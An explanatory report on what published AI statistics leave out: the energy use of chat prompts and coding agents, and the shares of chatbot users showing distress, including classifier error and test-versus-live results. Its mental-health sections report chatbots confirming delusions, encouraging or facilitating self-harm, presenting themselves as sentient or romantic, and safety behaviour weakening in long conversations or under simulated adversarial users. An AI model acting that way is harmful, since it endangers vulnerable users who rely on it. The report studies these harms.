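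Mytton calls the median justified for skewed data, but he would like Google to also publish the 90th and 99th percentiles and the energy per token, because leaving them out "could hide the worst-case load". Bistline and colleagues discuss companies that have to report emissions from the AI they buy. A company can't link a median for all Gemini users to its own prompts, models or region, and Bistline and colleagues regard the choice between a mean, a median and a range of percentiles as an open question.

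These requests are compatible with Google's choice of the median, which suits a person wondering about the effect of an ordinary chat. Someone planning power stations needs a total or a mean, and a company that runs agents needs the energy per token of the model it uses. High percentiles would show how much more energy the heaviest prompts use than ordinary ones. Of these numbers, Google's paper gives only the median.

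### Altman's unexplained average

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. As Elsworth and colleagues point out, Altman didn't explain how OpenAI arrived at this number or what equipment it covers, so nobody can properly compare it with other estimates.

"Average" is also ambiguous here. If 0.34 watt-hours is a mean, a billion queries use 340 megawatt-hours, but if it is a median, the total could be much higher. If the ratio of mean to median were the same as for the invented chatbot's messages, the total would be about 2,500 megawatt-hours.

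For the same reason, the two companies' figures don't show that Gemini is more efficient than ChatGPT. A company could truthfully report either a median of 0.2 watt-hours or a mean of 1.46 for the invented assistant in the second row of the table.

### Eight weeks with a coding agent

Agents are the clearest example of AI use that a figure for chat prompts leaves out. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) analysed his own use of Claude Code between May 31 and July 25, 2026. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this took about 170 kilowatt-hours of electricity, with a range of 70 to 330.

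Dividing the energy use by the number of prompts gives about 150 watt-hours per prompt, roughly 600 times Google's median of 0.24. At Google's median, the eight weeks of prompts would have used less than 0.3 kilowatt-hours. Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips, when the distance matters more.

Some press coverage got the result wrong. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* gives his "median prompt" as around 150 kilowatt-hours, a thousand times too much. At that rate, his prompts over eight weeks would have used as much electricity as about 15 American homes use in a year. The correct figure, 150 watt-hours, is also a mean. His median prompt could have used far less, because his use was very uneven. The average day took about 3 kilowatt-hours, while the heaviest, when several agents worked in parallel on a large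 geographic analysis, took about 11.

### Why the estimate depends on cache reads

Hausfather knows his token counts precisely, because Claude Code saves them on his computer. The uncertain part is how much energy each token takes.

After each step, such as reading a file or running a test, an agent sends the model the whole history of the task again, with the latest result added. To avoid reprocessing all of it, the provider stores intermediate results from earlier calls in a cache. Reading a token from the cache takes some energy, though less than processing a new one. In Hausfather's logs, 96% of all tokens were cache reads, and only 0.4% were text the model wrote.

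His calculation can be roughly reproduced with the default factors from Bistline and colleagues, which are 320 watt-hours per million tokens of new input and 960 per million tokens of output. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cache reads, so Hausfather assumes that they also use a tenth of the energy, or 32 watt-hours per million. The total then breaks down as follows:

- Cache reads, about 3,070 million tokens, use 98 kilowatt-hours.
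- New input, about 115 million tokens, uses 37 kilowatt-hours.
- Output, about 13 million tokens, uses 12 kilowatt-hours.

Adding 10% for data-centre overhead brings the sum to about 160 kilowatt-hours, close to Hausfather's 170. Cache reads account for two thirds of that. If a cache read took 1% of the energy of new input, the total would be about 65 kilowatt-hours, and at 25% it would be about 325. These totals are close to the ends of his range, so most of the uncertainty comes from this ratio. Counting every cached token as new input would give over 1,100 kilowatt-hours.

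Caching also explains why token counts overstate the energy use of agents. Hausfather's average prompt used nearly three million tokens, almost 3,000 times as many as a simple chat exchange, but only about 600 times as much energy.

Another weakness is that the factors rely on a token count Google didn't report. Bistline and colleagues derived the 320 watt-hours from Google's median of 0.24 by assuming that the median prompt involves about 500 tokens. If the median prompt involved 1,000, with the same mix of input and output, the factor would be half as large and Hausfather's estimate would fall to about 85 kilowatt-hours. His main figure for heavy use thus depends on Google's figure for light use, and it applies energy data from a Gemini model to Claude.

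Other errors could make the estimate too low. Bistline and colleagues warn that fixed factors tend to underestimate the energy agents use, since each token takes more energy to process when the history is long. Hausfather also tried two other sets of factors, and the results stayed between 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours. This is reassuring, although both sets share the original's assumption that a cache read takes about a tenth of the energy of new input.

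### Another user, and 500 programming tasks

Couch, who works in software, had similarly estimated in January 2026 that his median Claude Code session used about 41 watt-hours and his median day about 1,300. The median session had 24 requests to the model, of which he typed only five. The other 19 sent the model the results of the agent's own actions.

Couch based his energy factors on Epoch AI's estimate that a query with 100,000 tokens of input takes 40 watt-hours. He divided this between input and output in proportion to Anthropic's prices, and he calls the result "napkin math". His figures have some outside support. If all of Anthropic's revenue at the time, about $10 billion a year, had bought tokens that used as much energy per dollar as Couch's, serving customers would have taken about 85 megawatts. Epoch AI's Josh You had independently estimated more than 80 megawatts.

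Hausfather's median session used about 600 watt-hours, nearly 15 times as much as Couch's. The difference comes mostly from how the two men work. Both estimates work out to 50 to 70 watt-hours per million tokens, but Hausfather's median session had around ten million tokens, compared with about 0.6 million for Couch's. Hausfather often used many agents at once for large data analyses and thinks he is probably far out in the tail of users.

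Couch's numbers are skewed too. His median day used as much energy as 32 of his median sessions, although he usually runs only two or three at a time. A few long sessions probably account for much of his use, so even a figure for the median agent session could leave out most of the electricity agents use.

Larger experiments confirm that agents use far more tokens than chats. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models work on 500 real programming problems, four times each. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. The problem that used the most tokens took about seven million more than the one that used the fewest. Across the four runs of the same problem, the highest token count was typically twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest.

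The heavy runs did not reliably produce better work. Accuracy rose slightly from the lightest run to the next and then levelled off, and the heavy runs often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Some of the token use in the tail may therefore be waste that better agents could avoid. Users can't easily avoid it by planning ahead, because people's ratings of a task's difficulty only weakly predicted how many tokens it would use. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict their own token use, the predictions were almost always too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39.

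This experiment measured tokens, which overstate the difference in energy. A study from the Korean university KAIST, which Pal (2026) discusses in *AI's energy tax was already concerning*, measured energy directly. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* appears to cite the same study for its figure that agents can use 62 to 136 times the energy of a single model response. The school adds that most agents that companies have deployed are simple automations, so a multiple for the most demanding agents shouldn't be applied to all of them.

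### How much a few agents add

Agent tasks can account for most of the electricity used even when they are rare. Suppose that 99 of every 100 prompts are ordinary chats that use 0.24 watt-hours each, and the other is an agent task that uses Hausfather's figure of 150 watt-hours. The median is still 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean is 1.74, and the agent task uses 86% of the electricity.

If agent tasks of that size made up about one prompt in 600, they would use as much electricity as all the chats combined. Couch's median session works out to only about 8 watt-hours per typed prompt, and at that rate agent tasks would have to make up about one prompt in 35. The real mix of chats and agent tasks isn't public, and we can't estimate it from two enthusiastic users of one product.

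Even for heavy users, the amounts are modest. Hausfather calculates that a year of his agent use would take about 1.1 megawatt-hours, a tenth of what an average American household uses. It would cause about 370 kilograms of emissions, 2% of an average American's total. That is slightly more than running an electric clothes dryer and about half as much as a return flight between San Francisco and New York. He concludes that restraint by a small number of heavy users would make little difference and cleaner electricity would make much more. His emissions estimate assumes the average American power mix, because Anthropic doesn't disclose where its data centres are or what powers them.

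Correcting for what the median leaves out can also go too far. In *An open framework for AI emissions measurement*, Bistline calculates the emissions of one invented company in several ways. A common benchmark gives 54 tonnes a year, while the method with the most detailed data gives 3 to 4 tonnes. Replacing Google's median, which omits the tail, with such a benchmark would introduce a general overestimate.

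### What newer estimates add

In September 2026 Sustainable AI Group, a team of AI industry veterans, released a more systematic tool, the *CLEER Dashboard* (Heatmap News, *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?*, 2026). It estimates the energy use of models whose owners don't publish it. The group ran more than 2,400 tests on open models, which anyone can run on their own hardware, and matched each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it.

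The dashboard separates chats from agent sessions and shows light, typical and heavy sizes of each, which gives some idea of the spread. But it assigns every model the same number of tokens. This makes the comparison of energy per token fair, but leaves out differences in how many tokens models use for the same task, which can be large. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks.

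Individual users are still estimating their own impact. Wickham (2026), who had spent nearly $6,000 on tokens in six months, published his estimate in late November in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?* He started from the power draw of a server that could run Kimi K3, an open model, and assumed that the impact of his other AI use was proportional to what he paid for it. Prices also reflect profit margins and discounts, so they are a rough substitute for energy data. Hausfather had noted in August that Anthropic published no energy figures per prompt or per token, for agents or for ordinary chats.

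## What does the share of users in distress leave out?

Companies can report how much energy an ordinary prompt uses, but signs of serious distress are rare, so reports give the share of users who show them. The best-known shares are in OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), which estimated how many ChatGPT users and messages showed possible signs of three problems in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares of users into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

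| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several of these signs, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people. The categories are also easy to mix up. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, but OpenAI counted suicidal planning or intent separately and found it about twice as often.

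The shares describe what people type. They aren't diagnoses, and they don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. As Platformer points out, the wider mental health crisis began before ChatGPT existed.

The number of users in distress can also grow while their share stays the same. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February. If the shares had stayed the same, about 150,000 more people a week would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent. The update contains no new shares, so it is unknown whether they did stay the same.

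### The same people or different people

If the same 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning or intent every week, the share of users affected over a year is still 0.15%. If each week's 1.2 million are entirely different people, the yearly share is 52 times as high, at 7.8%, or about 62 million people. For a fixed group of users who are active every week, the relation is

yearly share = 52 × weekly share ÷ mean number of weeks per affected person.

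The yearly share is 1.95% if affected people show signs in four weeks of the year on average, and 0.78% if they show signs in ten.

The mean number of weeks can be misleading too. Suppose half of the 1.2 million are the same people every week and the other half are always new. Over a year, 600,000 people show signs every week and 31.2 million show them in only one week. The yearly share is about 4%, and the mean is about two weeks per affected person, even though half of the people affected in any week are affected all year. Someone who has a single bad week probably needs a different safeguard from someone who is in distress every week.

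The weekly period also makes the share look small next to ordinary health statistics. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a year, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers a week. The two figures also cover different populations, and serious thoughts of suicide are a broader category than the explicit signs of planning or intent that OpenAI counted.

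OpenAI could narrow the 0.15% to 7.8% range by counting distinct accounts over several months, but it would have to store very sensitive labels for longer. It would also have to allow for people who start or stop using ChatGPT during the year.

### Five messages a week, on average

The shares of users and messages can be combined to estimate how often an affected person sends a message that shows the sign. This also requires the total number of messages. National Review quotes a study by economists at Harvard and OpenAI that counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 messages per user. For emotional attachment, the calculation is:

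1. 0.03% of 18 billion messages is 5.4 million messages.
2. 0.15% of 700 million users is 1.05 million people.
3. Dividing the messages by the people gives a mean of about 5.1 messages per affected user per week.

This estimate is rough because it combines message counts from July with shares from October, and the study covers only consumer plans, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Rounding in the two shares alone could put the mean anywhere from about 4 to 6. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, but the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent.

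A mean of five messages a week doesn't show how the messages are spread among users. All 1.05 million people could send about five each. Or 99% of them could send one each while the remaining 1%, about 10,500 people, sent about 415 each, or 59 a day. OpenAI's two shares would be the same in both cases.

If those 10,500 people then doubled their messages of this kind, the share of users would stay at 0.15%, but the share of messages would rise from 0.03% to about 0.05%. Publishing both shares regularly could therefore reveal some growth in the tail, which a single pair of shares can't show.

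One person may well have a very high count. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* describes a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content without intervening. That count covers self-harm rather than attachment and isn't limited to one week, so it can't be compared directly with the mean of five.

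### How often ChatGPT responds badly

The shares measure how often a situation arises, but not how ChatGPT responds to it. The number of bad responses is the number of messages in which the situation arises multiplied by the fraction of them that get a bad response. OpenAI has published an estimate of how common these messages are, but only the relative change in bad responses.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It estimated that responses falling short of its guidelines became 65% less common in live traffic for severe mental health symptoms and for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. An 80% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 4%, or from 1% to 0.2%. With 5.4 million messages a week that show emotional attachment, a 4% rate would leave 216,000 bad responses a week, and a 0.2% rate would leave 10,800. Both counts would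 include slight failures as well as serious ones, because OpenAI counts every response that doesn't "fully comply" with its guidelines.

In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, automated grading rated the new model 97% compliant, which implies a failure rate of 3%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases in which its models were not yet responding well, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Multiplying 3% by 5.4 million messages would therefore not give the number of bad responses.

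The relative improvements also differ between the tests and live traffic:

| Area | Failures on difficult tests, before → after | Reduction on tests | Estimated reduction in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The way OpenAI chose the test cases may explain some of the difference. If a test consists largely of cases that an old model failed, the old model is almost certain to score badly. A new model with different weaknesses could score much better without being safer overall.

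OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, on difficult conversations. They found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses, depending on the area. But the clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the uncertainty comes from what counts as a bad response.

Since then, tests and live measurements have sometimes conflicted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes early results from A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different models. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the difficult tests of emotional reliance, but better in live use, with high statistical confidence.

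A larger discrepancy appeared in August 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported results from simulated conversations in which an artificial user pushes the model towards unsafe responses about self-harm. 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were safe, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced, so the failure rate tripled. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its online experiments and said it would investigate the difference.

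Both results could be correct if real users rarely behave like the simulated ones. The online experiments could also have been too small to detect a change. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.1 addendum that its A/B tests are relatively small and the results have wide error bars. At the shares from October 2025, a million messages would include only about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania, and only some of those would get a bad response.

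### Testing for something that affects 1 in 10,000

OpenAI has good reason to be cautious about these estimates. In a footnote to the October post, it compares its task to testing for a rare disease. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The two usual measures of such a test are recall, the fraction of real cases that it finds, and precision, the fraction of its flags that are correct. Suppose that 100 out of a million messages show a certain sign, and that a classifier finds 99 of them. Its recall is 99%, but its precision depends on how often it flags an ordinary message by mistake:

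| Ordinary messages wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct flags | Precision | Share of messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% | 0.02% |

The true prevalence is 0.01% in every row. Even in the last row, where the classifier wrongly flags only one ordinary message in 10,000, half of the flags are false and the share of flagged messages is twice the true prevalence.

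Researchers can correct for false alarms only if they know the false alarm rate very precisely. In the last row, subtracting a rate of 0.01% and adjusting for the one missed case gives the correct prevalence of 0.01%. Assuming a rate of 0.005% instead would give a prevalence of 0.015%, and assuming 0.015% would give 0.005%. This is why OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers it reports.

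OpenAI reports that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce that share even if no message showed real signs. OpenAI's October post doesn't give its detection system's precision or recall, or explain whether OpenAI corrected the shares for errors. False alarms would make the shares too high, and missed cases would make them too low.

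There is some evidence that random errors don't account for most of the flags. At 26 messages per user per week, random false alarms in 0.01% of messages would affect about 0.26% of users, most of them only once. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, so if it used the same classifier for users and messages, the flags are concentrated among fewer people than random errors would affect. But some errors could also be concentrated among a few users, for instance if a classifier kept misreading a novelist's drafts.

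Random errors would also distort comparisons between light and heavy users. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per message, a person who sends ten messages a week has a 0.1% chance of at least one false alarm that week, while a person who sends 1,000 has a chance of nearly 10%. Without a correction for this, heavy users would appear more distressed even if there was no real difference. False alarms would also inflate a yearly share more than a weekly one, because many would affect different people each week.

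Human reviewers can remove some false alarms, but there may be too many to check. At 18 billion messages a week, an error rate of 0.01% would produce about 1.8 million false alarms a week. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can alert a person the user has chosen if the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. Trained staff review each case before ChatGPT sends an alert. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

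### Whether anyone outside OpenAI can check

Platformer hoped OpenAI would publish updated data within six months or a year to show whether changes to the model had reduced the harms. OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change substantially as its definitions and methods improved, and that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. So a lower share in a later report would not prove progress unless OpenAI also applied the old method to the new data.

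The company's later updates mostly contain test scores and relative improvements. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), for example, reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Failures would have fallen by an eighth in the first case and by three quarters in the second.

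In October 2026 OpenAI published a report on teenagers. Its main figures, given in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), are that teenagers use ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day and that less than 2% use it for over three hours straight. These figures measure time rather than distress.

Measuring progress from the beginning would be difficult even with new data. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and didn't search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

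Steven Adler, who led safety research and products at OpenAI until late 2024, has called on AI companies to disclose more about their chatbots' effects on mental health. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes his warning that companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Raicu notes that the subtitle of OpenAI's October post highlights the 65% to 80% reduction in undesired responses. Without the rates before and after the reduction, outsiders can't calculate how many undesired responses remain.

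Still, OpenAI has published unflattering results. It disclosed that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and reported the worse self-harm scores in August 2026. Adler's criticism is strongest for the claims about live traffic, because they depend on conversations and classifiers that only OpenAI can examine.

Outsiders can create test accounts, but they can only answer a narrower question with them. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October 2026. It tested a feature that should alert parents to dangerous conversations. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts arrived.

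OpenAI disputed the tests. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, a spokesperson said alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that the only accounts to receive alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations. These tests can show that the alerts sometimes fail, but only OpenAI's records could show how often they fail for real families.

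## Do harms to users concentrate among the heaviest users?

OpenAI's figures for the share of users in distress each week don't show whether those people are also the heaviest users. If most harm happens to ordinary users, extra safeguards for heavy users will protect few people.

If every message from the invented chatbot's 100,000 users carried the same small risk of harming its sender, the heaviest 2.3% would suffer half of the harm because they send half of the messages. So finding many heavy users among the people harmed would not show that a heavy user's messages are riskier than a light user's. To show that, researchers have to compare the rate of harm per message or per conversation at different levels of use.

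### Emotional conversations among heavy voice users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab made a comparison like this in early 2025, but they measured emotional engagement rather than harm. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), they searched more than 3 million conversations for "affective cues", such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They used a language model for the search, so no person read the conversations.

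The researchers compared two groups who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on a given day became a "power user" for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of voice users. Power users showed every type of cue more often, and some types, such as pet names, more than twice as often. These are rates per conversation, so the gap isn't explained by power users having more conversations. Longer conversations might explain part of it, because they give a cue more chances to appear.

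The cues were also spread very unevenly among the power users. Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 of them who mostly spoke English. For most types of cue, most of these users showed the cue rarely, often in less than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers ranked power users by how often they showed each cue, not by how much they used ChatGPT, so the top tenth are the most emotionally engaged power users but not necessarily the heaviest. Since most power users rarely showed the cues, heavy use alone is a poor way to identify those who showed them often.

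A survey with 4,076 responses found only small differences between the two groups. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but this was a minority view in both groups. Over time, most power users' cues stayed level or became less frequent, while a small number showed them more often. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in these people's lives caused the increase. A cue is also not in itself a harm, since a person who seeks support may receive good support.

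### A trial that didn't randomize time

The same collaboration also ran an experiment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

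People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. These links remained after Phang and colleagues adjusted for each person's earlier scores, and the link with dependence was the strongest. When they divided the participants into tenths by total time, they found significant changes for the worse in the highest tenths on every measure except loneliness. People in the top tenth had most often been assigned the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. Among people who could choose their topics, heavier users devoted more of their conversations to small talk.

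The links were fairly weak. The correlation between time spent and the change in socializing was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. Dependence was also low overall, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

More importantly, participants chose how long to talk. Someone who went through a breakup during the month might see fewer friends and also spend more time with ChatGPT, even if the chatbot did no damage. Adjusting for earlier scores doesn't solve this, because the breakup happened later. People who socialized less at the start later used the chatbot slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09.

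The voice results show how misleading this kind of self-selection can be. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, most types of cue appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice led to more cues. They concluded that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. These people may also choose to have longer conversations.

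The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became less lonely but socialized less, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both changes. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest use was about 28 minutes, so the results may not apply to people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Researchers could test whether time itself causes harm by randomly assigning daily limits to people who already use chatbots heavily.

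### Rates per conversation in 1.5 million Claude chats

A larger study from Anthropic measured something closer to harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Clio, the company's system for studying conversations without reading them, and had Claude rate each relevant conversation for its potential to "disempower" the user in three ways:

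- Reality distortion means that the user may come to hold false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- Value-judgement distortion means that the user may adopt moral judgements that don't reflect their own values. In a severe case, the user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance.
- Action distortion means that the user may act against their own values. In a severe case, the user hands over decisions in many areas of life.

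Anthropic's summary gives approximate rates per conversation:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value-judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates measure potential harm, not confirmed harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over sending a message Claude had drafted, appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

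The severe rates are sensitive to rating errors. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale, but this measure counts mistaking "moderate" for "severe" as agreement. If Claude rated one in ten moderate cases of reality distortion as severe, those errors would add 0.04 percentage points to the severe rate, more than half of the reported 0.076%.

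About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software makes up about 40% of all conversations, so many of Claude's heaviest users could be programmers, while the people most at risk could use it much less.

The rates also rose with signs of vulnerability, attachment to Claude and dependency on it. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment in 1 in 1,200 and severe dependency in 1 in 2,500. Dependency is the closest of these to heavy use. In one group of conversations with severe dependency, which ran from 40 to more than 300 exchanges, users asked for guidance on choices as small as whether to shower or eat first. But Claude rated dependency and distortion from the same transcript, so part of the link could come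 from one alarming passage that raised both ratings.

None of these rates is per user, because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation. The 0.076% rate of severe potential for reality distortion corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, which could have come from 1,140 people with one each or from 57 people with twenty each. The study therefore can't show whether the risk is concentrated among a few people, or whether those people use Claude heavily. Anthropic suggests studying disempowerment at the user level, partly because its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and can miss patterns that develop over time.

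User complaints are unlikely to fill this gap. The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more positive ratings than average. Even users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs rated the conversations favourably. Potential for distortion became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

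### Whether safeguards weaken in long conversations

Heavy users would face a higher risk per message if safeguards became weaker as a conversation went on. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

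Two months later OpenAI reported better results from a new test, which used long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable, and that the newest was more reliable than its predecessor when users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm.

OpenAI's May 2026 update makes that figure harder to interpret. It reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that improvement was relative, the earlier rate of safe responses was at most 67%, because no rate can exceed 100%. If it was 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. These limits suggest that a model can score above 95% on one set of long conversations and still fail often on another. They don't mean ChatGPT had become less safe, because the tests and models differed from those of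 October.

In the same update, OpenAI addressed risks that develop over several conversations by introducing "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across multiple conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. These gains suggest the model had missed some dangers because it treated each conversation separately.

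### The chat logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on extreme cases. The researchers collected the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly caused psychological harm, many of them from a support group. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. A language model labelled 391,562 messages using 28 categories, and its labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

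These participants used chatbots very heavily. Their logs average about 20,600 messages per person, roughly half of them from the chatbot. The average ChatGPT user sends about 26 messages a week and would need more than seven years to send as many as the average participant. The median conversation was 14 messages long, but the mean was 82, so much of the use came from a small number of very long conversations.

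After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a message in which the chatbot portrayed itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. The researchers say such messages may keep people talking, or may result from people already being deeply involved.

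The participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, which the researchers checked by hand. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The study doesn't compare these responses with responses to light users, so it can't show that heavy use made the harmful ones more likely. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model.

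The sample also can't show how dangerous heavy use is, because it includes nobody who used a chatbot as heavily without being harmed. Even if every message carried the same risk, most people in a group selected for harm would be heavy users. People with long and dramatic logs may also be more likely to attract journalists or join a support group. Moore and colleagues say the sample isn't representative.

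### Rose's prevention paradox

Even if heavy users face a higher risk, ordinary users could still suffer most of the harm. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this argument about disease in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). A large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk because it contains so many more people. Rose distinguished a "high-risk" approach to prevention, which protects the most susceptible people, from one that covers a whole population.

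According to *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, moderate drinkers account for most of the disease that alcohol causes, although each heavy drinker faces a greater risk. Dementia followed a similar pattern over 29 years in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, by Walsh, Wallace and colleagues. Most people who developed dementia had been at normal risk, and most people at high risk never developed it.

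To see when this happens, suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the invented chatbot's ordinary users comes to harm in a year. The table shows what happens if the heaviest 1% face a higher risk:

| Risk for the heaviest 1%, relative to others | Cases among the 1,000 heaviest | Cases among the other 99,000 | Heaviest users' share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 times | 10 | 99 | 9% |
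| 59 times | 59 | 99 | 37% |
| 99 times | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 200 times | 200 | 99 | 67% |

If the heaviest users face ten times the risk of other users, heavy use is clearly dangerous, yet 91% of cases are among other users. Preventing every case among the heaviest users would avoid 10 of the 109 cases, while reducing everyone's risk by a fifth would avoid about 22. If the heaviest users face 200 times the risk, preventing their cases is the better choice because it would avoid 200 of the 299 cases, compared with about 60 from reducing everyone's risk by a fifth.

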